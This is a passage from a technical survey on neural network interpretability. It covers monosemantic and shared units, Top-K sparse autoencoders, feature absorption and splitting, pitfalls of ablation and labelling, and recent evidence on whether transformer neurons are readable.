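Some researchers argue that monosemantic units make a network worse and that training should discourage them. In *Learning from Emergence*, Wang, Di and colleagues (2024) proposed that large language models perform well partly because they have fewer such units. When the researchers silenced a unit that responded to French, the loss on French text rose less in larger models. But larger models may have more units that can do the same job, so this result does not show that monosemantic units are harmful.

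In *Learning Towards Emergence*, Wang, Di and colleagues (2025) tested the idea by discouraging monosemantic units during training. Their method, L2E, gives a unit's activation z the score

(z − z̄)²/s²,

where z̄ is the unit's average activation and s² is its variance. The method penalises the highest 2% of scores in two middle layers. It acts on the outputs of whole transformer layers, not on the hidden units that compete in the Sparse Transformer.

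The score measures how unusual an activation is, not how many features the unit responds to. If a unit's activation is 1 for 1% of inputs and 0 for the rest, its score when active is 99, whether those inputs all contain the same feature or half contain one feature and half an unrelated one. L2E may therefore discourage rare, strong activations in general.

The researchers trained models with 70 million, 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters for a tenth of the usual number of steps, then tested them on three sets of questions without giving them examples first. L2E raised the largest model's average accuracy from 56.4% to 57.5%. It raised the 410-million-parameter model's accuracy by 0.9 points, the same as ordinary dropout did. On one of the three sets, which has mostly four-way multiple-choice questions, every model scored below the 25% expected from guessing. These results are weak evidence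 that monosemantic units hold back performance.

The claim that larger models are less monosemantic is also disputed. L2E's score fell as models grew from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, but *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?* (2024) found no clear relation between monosemanticity and size. It also found that reducing the correlation between a model's features, its proxy for greater monosemanticity, improved the results of training on human preferences.

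The drawbacks of sparse training are better established than the benefits of suppressing specialised units. The Top-K language models discussed earlier predicted text less well than ordinary models of the same width. The Sparse Transformer avoids a higher loss by using more units. Weight-sparse models need the most computation, 100 to 1,000 times as much as dense models of similar ability, in both training and use.

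The drop in performance may come from Top-K's limit on how many units can contribute to each prediction, rather than from specialisation itself. To separate the two effects, one could train models with the same width and number of winners, and add a term to the loss, as Leavitt and Morcos did, to make the units more or less selective. If performance hardly changed with selectivity, most of the drop would be due to the small number of winners.

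## Shared latents in sparse autoencoders

Most existing language models were trained without competition between units. Researchers can add competition afterwards by training a sparse autoencoder on a model's activations to separate features that share units. But a Top-K autoencoder is also a sparse competitive layer, so features may share its latents too.

### How a Top-K autoencoder works

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained Top-K autoencoders on activations from the language models GPT-2 small and GPT-4. The input x is the list of activations at one point in the model for one token. The autoencoder subtracts a learned vector b from x. Its encoder then scores each latent with a weighted sum of the resulting numbers, and Top-K with masking turns the scores into the latents' activations.

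Each latent also has a direction, a list of decoder weights with the same length as x. The decoder multiplies each winner's direction by its activation, adds up the results and adds b back. For example, if k is 2 and the winners have directions d₁ and d₂ with activations 3 and 2, the reconstruction is 3d₁ + 2d₂ + b. Training reduces the squared distance between the reconstruction and x.

As in the SDMLP, errors reach only the winners, so latents can die. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents died without countermeasures. They therefore started each latent's encoder weights parallel to its decoder direction and added a second loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the winners missed. With these changes, only 7% of the 16 million latents in their largest autoencoder were dead.

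The main loss rewards accurate reconstruction and has no term for what each latent means. Latents will therefore represent one feature each only if that lets the k winners reconstruct the input accurately.

### Concepts that occur together

*The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* argues that it often isn't. The paper models each input as a sum of directions, one for every concept present, and describes an autoencoder with three numbers. The rate R is the average number of active latents, and the distortion D is the average squared error. The polysemanticity is

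P = (1/m) Σᵢ (1 − maxⱼ cos²(dᵢ, vⱼ)),

where dᵢ is the direction of latent i, vⱼ is the direction of concept j and m is the number of latents. A latent that points exactly along one concept adds 0 to the sum. A latent halfway between two perpendicular concepts has a cos² of 1/2 with each, so it adds 1/2.

Suppose 10 of 1,000 passages mention both salt and pepper, 5 mention only salt and 2 mention only pepper. The two concepts have perpendicular directions of length 1. As in the paper's simplified setting, a latent either adds its concepts in full or adds nothing. The table compares several autoencoders, with errors and activations summed over all passages.

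| Latents | Winners allowed | Total error | Total activations | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| salt; pepper | 1 | 10 | 17 | 0 |
| salt + pepper; salt | 1 | 2 | 15 | 0.25 |
| salt + pepper; salt; pepper | 1 | 0 | 17 | 0.17 |
| salt; pepper | 2 | 0 | 27 | 0 |

When only one latent can win and each concept has its own, the autoencoder misses one concept in each of the ten passages that mention both. If a joint latent replaces the pepper latent, the autoencoder makes errors only in the two passages that mention pepper alone, and it uses fewer activations. In this example, sharing lowers the error whenever the two concepts occur together more often than pepper occurs alone.

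Adding a third latent removes the remaining error but leaves the joint latent in place. Co-occurrence therefore differs from scarcity and chance, which matter less as a layer gets wider. Gao and colleagues point out that, in the extreme case, an autoencoder with unlimited latents and one winner per input could reconstruct every input perfectly without finding any structure in the data.

Whether sharing reduces the error depends on how often concepts occur together, not on how correlated they are. If two concepts each occur independently in 60% of inputs, both are present in 36% and the second occurs alone in 24%. With one winner, sharing reduces the error even though the concepts are uncorrelated. If both are present in 1% of inputs and each occurs alone in another 2%, they are strongly correlated, but sharing increases the error. Sharing for this reason should be less of a problem when features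 are very rare. This fits a result cited in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026), that autoencoders fully recover the true features only if those features are extremely sparse.

The paper's most general theorem concerns the lowest rate an autoencoder can achieve within given limits on D and P. Tightening the limit on P cannot lower this rate, because a stricter limit leaves fewer autoencoders to choose from. For the same reason, it cannot reduce the lowest distortion achievable at a given rate.

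A more specific result gives the size of the cost. In the simplified setting, every efficient monosemantic autoencoder satisfies

D + R = the average number of concepts present.

The passages in the example contain 27 mentions, which equals the error plus the number of activations both with one winner (10 + 17) and with two (0 + 27). For the autoencoder with a joint latent and a salt latent, that sum is only 17, from an error of 2 and 15 activations. A monosemantic autoencoder would need at least 25 activations to match that error.

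This equation holds only if the concepts are perpendicular and each latent is either fully on or fully off. The researchers also trained Top-K autoencoders on artificial data with 20 concepts in six dimensions, too few for all the concepts to be perpendicular. Penalising polysemanticity again increased either the error or the number of active latents.

The definition of P also depends on the concepts one starts with. If salt and pepper nearly always appear together, a language model might represent "salt and pepper" as one concept, and the joint latent would then be monosemantic. Latents that combine co-occurring concepts may be easier to describe than the shared units in the toy models discussed earlier, where scarcity tended to combine features that never occurred together. They are still misleading when only one of the concepts is present.

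### Testing the usual measures

Since a language model's true concepts are unknown, researchers use substitutes for P. The paper tests nine of them from SAEBench, a standard set of evaluations. It compares pairs of autoencoders in which one has no more active latents and no more error than the other. The researchers expect that autoencoder to be at least as polysemantic as the other, and they count how often each measure ranks the pair the opposite way. A measure that ranked pairs at random would do so half the time.

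For Top-K autoencoders trained on Gemma, a family of language models from Google, AutoInterp did worst, disagreeing on 89% of pairs. AutoInterp is an explanation score like the one for the Sparse Transformer. Unlearning disagreed on 76%, disentanglement on 73% and spurious correlation removal on 61%. Targeted probe perturbation, isolation and absorption were close to chance, at 48% to 53%. Splitting did slightly better, at 44%, and sparse probing, which tests whether a few latents can identify a known concept, did best, at 35%. For ReLU autoencoders, only splitting disagreed on fewer than half of the pairs.

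These failures are weaker evidence than they seem. The theorem concerns the best autoencoder within each set of limits, but the test compares individual autoencoders. A poorly trained autoencoder can have more active latents, more error and more polysemanticity than another, and an accurate measure would then fail the test. The theorem would also hold for any score in place of P, even a meaningless one, so we can't use it to determine which measures are accurate.

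### Comparing latents with the base model

In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) used labelled text to measure sharing. They studied Gemma-2-2B and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 with 8 billion parameters. Their concepts were the labels in five datasets: four word classes, four news topics, six emotions, seven kinds of named entity and 14 categories of encyclopedia entry.

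Each concept's list contained the 80 units with the highest average activation for that concept. In Gemma, about 38% of the base model's units that appeared on any of the four word-class lists (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs) appeared on all four. For an autoencoder with about 16,000 latents, the figure was just over 18%, so between 23% and 47% of the top latents for nouns, for example, were also on all three other lists. An autoencoder with about 65,000 latents had less overlap on every dataset.

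A latent can be on all four lists without being polysemantic. For example, one that responds to medical text would be active for both medical nouns and medical verbs. But sharing made it hard to remove one word class without affecting the rest. When Fereidouni and colleagues silenced the most active latents for one class in the smaller autoencoder, accuracy fell by 62 percentage points for that class and by the same amount, on average, for the other three.

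A shared unit may still respond differently to each concept, for example weakly to nouns and strongly to verbs. To measure this, they defined a concept separability score. Let fᵢ be the distribution of a unit's activations for concept i, C the number of concepts and M the average of the C distributions. The score is

√(J / log₂ C), where J = H(M) − (1/C) Σᵢ H(fᵢ)

and H is entropy in bits. J is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much the distributions differ. The score is 0 when they are identical and 1 when none of them overlap. The table gives the average over all units for Gemma.

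| Dataset | Base units | 16,000 latents | 65,000 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word classes | 0.343 | 0.539 | 0.600 |
| News topics | 0.366 | 0.650 | 0.709 |
| Emotions | 0.322 | 0.431 | 0.446 |
| Encyclopedia entries | 0.405 | 0.621 | 0.680 |
| Named entities | 0.308 | 0.581 | 0.621 |

For the DeepSeek model, the average over the five datasets rose from 0.36 for base units to 0.67 for latents.

Higher separability does not always mean less sharing. A unit with a different range of activations for each word class would score 1, although all four classes share it. The square root also raises the score for partial separation. A unit that separates nouns and verbs from adjectives and adverbs, but not the classes within each pair, has a J of 1 bit and a score of √(1/2), or 0.71. Any unit whose activations all come from one concept also scores 1. As with entropy, this makes rarely active latents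 look selective, which may account for part of the gain.

These autoencoders use JumpReLU, which keeps every latent whose score exceeds a learned threshold, so the number of winners varies. The results probably apply to Top-K as well. *Gemma Scope* (2024), which introduced the Gemma autoencoders, reports that the two types had about equally interpretable latents, whether people or language models judged them.

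### The most dominant latents

A simple average over latents can hide problems in the few that matter most, so Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, consider how much each latent contributes. They want latents to serve as "atomic interpretable units", the basic pieces of an explanation, and set out five criteria: each latent represents one concept, each concept has one latent, the latents together cover all the concepts, no latents are dead, and only a few are active for any input.

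A latent's dominance is its share of the total activation on an input, averaged over inputs. If the active latents have activations of 5, 4 and 1, their shares are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Across more than 600 autoencoders of seven types, the ten most frequently active latents typically supplied 7.8% of the total activation, even though each autoencoder had thousands of latents. In some autoencoders they supplied over 30%.

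To test whether latents are monosemantic, Zhang and Wang used a different kind of explanation score. They gave a language model a latent's description and three new examples, with low, medium and high activation, and asked it to rank the examples by activation. Guessing would be right one time in six. The model ranked the examples correctly 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of latents, compared with 64.1% for the rest. The gap was larger for Top-K autoencoders, at 59.2% against about 64%. JumpReLU and Gated autoencoders showed no significant gap, although Zhang and Wang suspect that the settings they used left too many latents active in both.

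The overall difference is small, and a low score may mean only that a latent is hard to describe. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) objects to this kind of test because people may recognise a pattern they cannot put into words. However, Zhang and Wang also tested 210 autoencoders on artificial data with known concepts, a test that required no descriptions. Dominant latents were again less likely to be active for only one concept.

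Dominant latents also tended to be more redundant. Zhang and Wang counted two latents as redundant if their decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In a typical autoencoder, a latent in the most dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many redundant partners as the average active latent.

Redundant latents can be active in different contexts and still have nearly the same effect, a pattern called feature sharding. In a Top-K autoencoder trained on the language model Pythia-160M, one latent responded to "the" and another to possessives such as "whose". In a sample of text, they were active 316 and 57 times, but only seven times together. Yet adding either latent's direction to the model's activations changed the output in very similar ways, and both made the word "aim" more likely. Someone looking only at what activates these latents would think they had separate roles.

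### Feature splitting and absorption

Like sharding, feature splitting can make a latent look consistent and still mislead. In feature splitting, a broad latent in a small autoencoder becomes several narrower ones in a larger autoencoder. According to *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026), the broad latent activates on roughly the same inputs as the narrower latents combined, and few of those inputs activate more than one narrower latent.

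Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found one latent for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for those that start with a capital "L". Both are easy to understand, and the distinction is sometimes useful. But anyone who found only the lowercase latent and assumed it covered both cases would miss every token that starts with a capital "L".

Feature absorption is harder to notice. In an autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B, latent 6510 was active for most tokens that start with "s" but not for "short". Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", was active instead. Its direction was only about a fifth as well aligned with "starts with S" as latent 6510's, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount of that feature. Silencing latent 1085 greatly reduced the model's ability to name the first letter of "short". After Chanin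 and colleagues removed the "starts with S" part of its direction, silencing it no longer had a significant effect.

The reason is the same as in the salt and pepper example. "Short" never occurs without "starts with S", so the autoencoder can represent both by activating one latent instead of two, without adding error. Chanin and colleagues reproduced this with four artificial features. When the features occurred independently, each latent learned one. When the second feature occurred only with the first, the first latent learned not to activate if both were present, and the second latent represented both.

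Unit entropy can miss both sides of this problem. A latent that is active only for words starting with "s" has an entropy of 0 over first letters, however many of those words it misses. The "short" latent also has an entropy of 0, even though it adds two features to the reconstruction.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones and some Top-K autoencoders they trained themselves. It was more common in wider autoencoders and in those with fewer active latents. Their figures are probably too low, because they counted a case only if the main latent did not activate at all and a single other latent had clearly taken over its role.

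### Why latents may still be easier to read than neurons

Even imperfect latents can be easier to interpret than the model's own neurons. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders with up to 34 million latents on the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. Randomly chosen latents were more interpretable and more specific than randomly chosen neurons. Most latents were not simply copies of neurons, since 82% had no strongly correlated neuron. One latent responded to both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. Changing latents' activations also affected the model's output in ways that fit the latents' descriptions.

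*Llama Scope* (2024) gives a similar impression for Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-4o rated 768 randomly chosen latents, and the researchers checked some of them by hand. They found about 10% uninterpretable. Scores for Top-K latents did not differ significantly from scores for the latents of standard autoencoders.

The comparison by Fereidouni and colleagues also favours latents, but it probably exaggerates their advantage. The "neurons" in the base models are coordinates of the hidden state that each layer passes to the next, and no activation function acts on these coordinates to make features line up with them. Comparing latents with hidden units that have an activation function would be a harder test.

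Latents also leave out part of what the model represents. The autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet left up to 35% of the variance in its activations unexplained. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the reconstruction from 16 million latents, its prediction loss rose to that of a model trained with about 10% as much computation.

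## What a shared unit means for reading a network

People often study a network's units to find out what it has learned. They look at the inputs that activate a unit, label it, silence it to check the label, and follow its connections to other units. Any of these steps can be misleading when tasks share the unit, in a Top-K layer as much as in an ordinary network.

### A unit labelled from one task

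Suppose a Top-K network has learned to tell frogs from ships (task A) and trucks from horses (task B). One unit wins for 900 of 1,000 frogs, 20 of 1,000 ships, 400 of 1,000 trucks and none of 1,000 horses. A researcher studying task A with only the frog and ship pictures labels the unit "frog", because its class entropy is 0.10 nats, or 1.1 effective classes, and 98% of its activations come from frogs. With the pictures from both tasks, its entropy would be 0.69 nats, or 2.0 effective classes, and only 68% of its activations would come from frogs.

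She then silences the unit to check the label. Accuracy on frogs falls from 92% to 80%, while accuracy on ships stays the same. Accuracy on trucks also falls, from 90% to 84%, but she has no truck examples, so she can't notice. If she had silenced the unit to make the network forget frogs, she would have damaged task B as well. Her experiment is good evidence that the unit helps the network recognise frogs, but not that this is all the unit does.

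### What labels leave out

Using pictures from both tasks might not have changed the label, because people usually label a unit from the examples that activate it most. Suppose the unit's activation is between 0.8 and 1 for frogs and between 0.3 and 0.6 for trucks. Its 100 strongest examples would then all be frogs, even if trucks supplied 30% of its activations. A random sample of twenty pictures that activate the unit would work better, because it would miss the trucks less than once in a thousand tries. But if trucks supplied only 1% of the activations, the sample would miss them 82% of the time.

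*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* describes two neurons in the language model Pythia-6.9B that both activate on JavaScript. The researchers used each neuron to pick out JavaScript functions from code in several languages, by selecting the functions with the highest activations. They scored the selections with F1, which combines the share of selected functions that are JavaScript with the share of all JavaScript functions that were selected, and is 1 for a perfect selection. One neuron scored 0.98 and the other 0.09, barely better than the 0.06 for a random selection. The second neuron also responded to related languages and web-programming syntax in general. A label based on a few JavaScript examples would have seemed right for both neurons.

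Labels based on inputs can also miss what a unit contributes to the output. Shone and Dunlap report that the automatic description of the "John" unit, introduced at the start, does not mention John. Cammarata had a similar problem with a Titanic neuron that seemed to have several unrelated uses. In many of these cases, the neuron was detecting that "boat" came next, but his labelling tool used only the text before the activation.

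### Silencing and steering in a competitive layer

Competition complicates ablation, the silencing of a unit to see what changes. In the earlier layer with scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2, two winners and subtraction, the activations are (0.3, 0.1, 0, 0). If we silence the second unit after the competition, they become (0.3, 0, 0, 0). If we remove it before the competition, the third unit wins in its place and the best losing score drops to 0.2, which gives (0.7, 0, 0.4, 0). The first unit's activation more than doubles, although its score is the same. Part of any change in the network's behaviour may therefore come from the changes in the first and third units rather than from the loss of the second.

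Researchers often set a unit to its average activation instead of zero, because zero may be an unusual value for it. For a shared unit, this average depends on which task's data is used. If the frog-and-truck unit has an activation of 1 whenever it wins, its average is 0.46 over task A and 0.20 over task B. Setting it to 0.46 everywhere would make it active for every picture of a horse, though it normally never is.

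Steering has the same weakness as ablation. Suppose the unit's output weights are 2 for frogs and 1.5 for trucks. Adding 1 to its activation raises the frog total by 2 and the truck total by 1.5. In a test that offers only "frog" and "ship" as answers, the change would seem to affect only frogs.

### One weight, many connections

A weight between two shared units is harder to interpret than either unit. AISafety.info, an educational website, gives the example of two connected units with five meanings each. The single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections between features, and a path through a third such unit would stand for 125.

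Suppose the frog-and-truck unit has a positive weight to a unit in a later layer that responds to ponds and roads. Training may have produced this weight because frogs suggest ponds, because trucks suggest roads, or both. The weight also makes frogs suggest roads, and the network needs other weights to offset that side effect. Someone who labelled the units "frog" and "pond" would find one sensible connection and miss the rest. One has to remove the weight and compare the effects on frog pictures and truck pictures to learn which connections matter.

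### Silence on a test set

A unit that is inactive on a test set may still respond to other inputs. If a unit is inactive on N randomly chosen inputs, we can be 95% confident that it is active on less than about 3/N of such inputs. For 10,000 inputs, the limit is 0.03%, or 300 activations per million inputs. Tigges and colleagues give the example of a neuron for Colorado with a rare second use for tornadoes, which a small sample of text could easily miss.

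This limit applies only to inputs of the kind tested. Showing the frog-and-truck unit more ships won't teach the researcher how it responds to trucks. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) makes this objection to recent work on readable neurons and calls for tests on nonsense text, system prompts, attempts to break a model's safety rules, and patterns that the model must learn from the prompt. Interpretability is supposed to help with unexpected behaviour, so a description that fits only familiar text has limited value.

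A related problem appears in models trained to forget dangerous knowledge. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined models that others had trained to forget certain cybersecurity material. Most of the training methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. A model's failure to answer the test questions therefore doesn't show that the units used to answer them have lost that function.

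### Reading the set of winners

One remedy for the ambiguity of a shared unit is to read all the winners together. A layer of 1,000 units with 10 winners has about 2.6 × 10²³ possible sets of winners, so specifying one set takes about 78 bits, compared with 10 for a single unit. There are enough sets that every kind of input could have its own, even if each unit in it also belongs to many others.

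In the example, the shared unit might win alongside units for wet skin and pond plants when the picture shows a frog, and alongside units for wheels and windscreens when it shows a truck. A researcher can tell from these other units which use of the shared unit applies. The researcher can also ablate the shared unit more selectively, by silencing it only when several of the frog-related units are winning, which should leave the processing of most truck pictures unaffected.

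A network uses very few of the possible sets. The 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 can produce at most 50,000 sets, and many of these may occur only once, so we can't work out what each set means by collecting examples of it. We have to compare sets by how many units they share, as in the digit networks with local winner-take-all described earlier. If all units were equally likely to win, two unrelated sets of ten would share 0.1 units on average, and only about one pair in 12,000 would share three or more, so an overlap of three would be evidence that two sets are related. Greedy units weaken this test because they belong to many unrelated sets.

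Sets are also harder to read when a picture contains several things. A picture of a frog on a truck might activate five units from the usual frog set and five from the usual truck set, and the result could resemble the set for something else. A list of ten units shows which pictures the network treats alike, but it doesn't explain why.

### Splitting a unit by what drives it

Another remedy is to divide a shared unit into several "virtual" units, according to which earlier units activate it. *PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method for this, which assumes that each of a unit's meanings has its own circuit in the layers below and that these circuits meet at the shared unit.

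The method starts with the 100 images that activate the unit most. For each image, it calculates how much every unit i in the layer below contributes,

Rᵢ = aᵢ × ∂a/∂aᵢ,

where aᵢ is that unit's activation and a is the activation of the unit under study. The derivative measures how strongly a changes with aᵢ. If the connection is direct, this is simply the weight. The method then sorts the 100 lists of contributions into clusters with k-means, a standard procedure that assigns each item to the nearest of a chosen number of centres. Each centre becomes a virtual unit. For a new image, one calculates the contributions and finds the nearest centre.

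Suppose the frog-and-truck unit receives a weight of 0.9 from a wet-skin unit, 0.5 from a wheel unit and 0.01 from a sky unit. A frog under a bright sky activates these units at 1, 0 and 2. Multiplying each activation by its weight gives contributions of 0.9, 0 and 0.02. A truck under the same sky gives contributions of 0, 0.5 and 0.02. The sky unit is the most active input in both pictures, but it contributes little because its weight is so small.

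Dreyer and colleagues tested this on units near the end of three image networks of different depths. One unit responded to both lipstick and wild boar, and the method separated the two. Another responded to white spots, and the method split these into two more closely related groups, spots on dark round objects and spots on birds' wings. Some units, such as one for lines and one for the structure of coral, looked monosemantic from the start.

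To score the groups, they cropped each image to the part that mattered for the unit and compared the crops with CLIP, a model trained on images and text. Crops should be similar within a group and different between groups. The method produced better groups than an earlier one that clusters images by the activity of the unit's whole layer. Its groups were nearly as good as those from clustering the crops directly with a separate vision model, which they treated as an ideal. The whole layer's activity is a worse guide because it also responds to things that have little to do with the unit. For example, some of the images for a unit that detects vegetation on the horizon also contained airplanes or boats, which changed the layer's activity.

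These results are encouraging, but the score depends on CLIP, and no people judged the groups. The choice of images is a bigger limitation. If a unit responds to both frogs and trucks but its 100 strongest examples are all frogs, the method will split the frogs into two groups and miss the trucks. Taking examples from the whole range of activation would solve this problem. K-means also produces two clusters whenever k is set to 2, so a split doesn't prove that a unit has two meanings. It would help to compare the distance between a unit's clusters with the distance found in units known to be monosemantic.

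The method also splits a unit based only on what activates it, without accounting for the unit's effect on the output. It might divide the "John" unit into one virtual unit for password cracking and another for the Gospels, even though both would push the output towards the same word. If two tasks share a unit because they need the same step, splitting the unit by its inputs could hide that step.

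### Several meanings, or one that has no name

A unit that responds to both frogs and trucks may still have a single meaning. Perhaps it responds to green things, and the 400 trucks that activate it are the green ones. A network may also rely on properties that people have no word for, which are harder to think of than "green".

People can always invent a common property after seeing what activates a unit, so a proposed concept should also predict the unit's response to new inputs. If the unit detects green, leaves should activate it and red frogs shouldn't. AISafety.info describes a similar test for a unit that responds to cat faces and car fronts. If this unit represented something like sleekness, snakes and ferrets should also activate it. Researchers generated many images that strongly activated units like this one and found only cats and cars. This counts against sleekness, but it can't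 exclude every property that cats and cars might share.

Units in neighbouring layers also provide evidence about whether a unit has one meaning or several. A unit that responds to both frogs and trucks is more likely to have one meaning if a single earlier unit for green drives both responses than if wet skin drives one and wheels drive the other. It also matters whether later units treat the two cases alike. Cammarata uses this kind of evidence against a well-known example of superposition that he and Chris Olah found in Inception v1. A car feature seemed to be spread over several dog units, and they had assumed that later units combined those signals to recover the car. He now reports that no later unit does this.

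A unit's history can explain why it responds to things that seem unrelated in the finished network. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later also "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He calls this pattern recursive generalization, and thinks it explains most of the apparent polysemanticity that remains in current models. Knowing the history makes the combination understandable, but the neuron still responds to both, so silencing it to study "iy" would also affect how the network processes "do it yourself".

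One can also check whether the same combination appears in separately trained networks. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* assumes that a neuron dominated by one feature is likely to have a counterpart in other models, while arbitrary mixtures should differ between models. Like the earlier retraining test, this check can rule out chance as the explanation more easily than it can rule out scarcity.

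### Are neurons readable after all?

How serious these problems are depends on how common polysemantic units are, and researchers changed their views on this considerably during 2026. In this debate, "neurons" are the hidden units of a transformer, not the latents of an autoencoder. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) had concluded that the neuron was not a natural unit for human understanding. As Cammarata recalls, the median neuron in that study scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. In another 2023 project, which he started at OpenAI, only about 1.7% of neurons counted as interpretable by the most generous measure. By contrast, he estimates that roughly 90% of the neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job.

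Some of the change comes from choosing a better unit to study. A weight matrix turns the activations of a block's hidden units into the block's output. Earlier comparisons with autoencoders treated the coordinates of this output as the neurons. Arora and colleagues instead used the activations before the matrix, where features are more likely to align with units.

Arora and colleagues tested both choices of unit, activations and outputs, on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is", and the difference between the two words' scores measures that preference. They ranked units by their estimated effect on this difference, kept the highest-ranking ones as the circuit and set all the others to their average activations. A circuit is faithful if its units alone preserve the difference, and complete if removing them makes the difference disappear.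 Circuits of activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of outputs. When they also used a better method for estimating effects, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect results, and neurons did as well as autoencoder latents.

They then traced how the related chat model answers a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The circuit had 257 neurons. They selected 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted these into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". When they suppressed the Texas group, the model named capitals of other states. Changing the activation of just one "say a capital" neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital in most of 50 such questions.

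This is strong evidence that individual neurons can play understandable roles in a computation. It doesn't show that the neurons have only those roles, because each test used only sentences for the task being studied. A network could use the same 200 neurons for subject–verb agreement and for a hundred other tasks, and each task would still have a small circuit. The 23 selected neurons are also only 9% of the Texas circuit, and Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. There are even more connections than neurons, and in a test with up to 1,000 neurons, they needed about 100,000 connections to recover more than 80% of the model's behaviour.

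Shone and Dunlap's evidence is more direct because they examined what a neuron adds to the model. Each neuron always adds the same list of numbers, multiplied by its activation. They interpreted this list with the J-lens, which reads out the concepts a model represents in its middle layers. The J-lens's labels are estimates because, as Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) explain in *Circuits Updates*, it averages measurements of how small changes at many places in a text affect later results, and some of these measurements are very noisy.

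Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most layers. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. In their second study, neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons also steered models about as well as trained methods did. So neurons can be useful even if some have more than one meaning.

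Cammarata claims that networks with too few units don't combine unrelated features in one unit. He retrained versions of Inception v1 with an improved design but the same size and training data. Almost none of the units in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99% to 100% in the improved one. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small ones had broader units, such as one for all cars, while the large ones had separate units for many kinds of car.

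This conflicts with the toy models, in which scarcity led single units to represent unrelated features. A possible reason is that the features in most toy models are independent, so no broader category covers them. In photographs, a network that has too few units to give each of twenty kinds of car its own can use one unit for "car" and still do fairly well. But the compressed copy of the Sparse Transformer, discussed earlier, did develop units with several apparently unrelated uses. That copy had to reproduce thousands of specialised units exactly, so broader categories may not have helped. Both outcomes seem possible, depending on what the network has to learn.

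*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* found that larger language models have more neurons that match across models, but that these make up a smaller share of all their neurons. The study compared neurons' activity on the same 10 million tokens in different models, with up to 30 billion parameters. It called two neurons Rosetta neurons if each was the other's closest match in the other model. The number of Rosetta neurons grew as a power of the total number of neurons, with an exponent between about 0.5 and 0.7, so a model with 50 times as many neurons would have only 7 to 15 times as many Rosetta neurons. Untrained networks had few matches and no such trend.

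Rosetta neurons were more selective in larger models, by the kurtosis measure described earlier, while the average kurtosis of the other neurons stayed near zero. In image models, GPT-5.4 examined the 20 images that activated each neuron most strongly and judged whether they reflected a single feature. The share of neurons that met this test rose with model size for Rosetta neurons and fell for the others.

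The proposed explanation for this is a model in which features compete for a limited number of neurons. The importance of the feature with rank r is proportional to r^(−β), with β above 1, and the number of features that get a clean neuron grows as N^(1/β), where N is the number of neurons. If β is 2, a network needs four times as many neurons to represent twice as many features cleanly. The observed exponents correspond to a β between about 1.4 and 2. However, the model is built on the assumption that there are more features than neurons, so its good fit doesn't prove that the remaining neurons are polysemantic. A neuron with no match in another network may instead reflect a different way of dividing the world into features.

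The large share of less selective neurons is still difficult to reconcile with Cammarata's 90%. The measures differ, since he judged neurons mainly by their strong activations, with help from AI agents, while kurtosis measures only a neuron's effect on the vocabulary. The descriptions by Tigges and colleagues also apply mainly to strong activations. From a description alone, a language model could distinguish passages where a neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. That accuracy is less informative when a neuron is rarely strongly active, as most are. If a neuron fires in 1% of passages and the description is wrong 5% of the time, whether or not the neuron fires, only 16% of the passages it picks out will activate the neuron.

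The most detailed criticism so far concerns the number of neurons at work. inneratom-ai asked how many neurons each of 23 open models needs to keep its loss from rising by more than 2.9%, the rise that Tigges and colleagues had measured after silencing most of one model's expert units. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Tigges and colleagues had left a block of units untouched in their test, and counting that block raised the share kept in the model they tested from 7.8% to about 18%. These results don't show that the neurons are polysemantic, but 286,000 neurons per token would be too many for anyone to read even if each had only one meaning.

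Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, offers a way to reconcile some of these findings. She expects features to overlap in the hidden state passed between layers, where many features must fit into few dimensions, but not in the hidden units that compute with them. She argues that superposition in both places would create too much interference, and she doubts that correcting the errors would be worthwhile. She also cites a method for decomposing a model's weights that found fewer active components than neurons in the MLP blocks. If she is right, the coordinates of the hidden state should be hard to read and the hidden units much easier, which fits the 100-fold difference that Arora and colleagues found.

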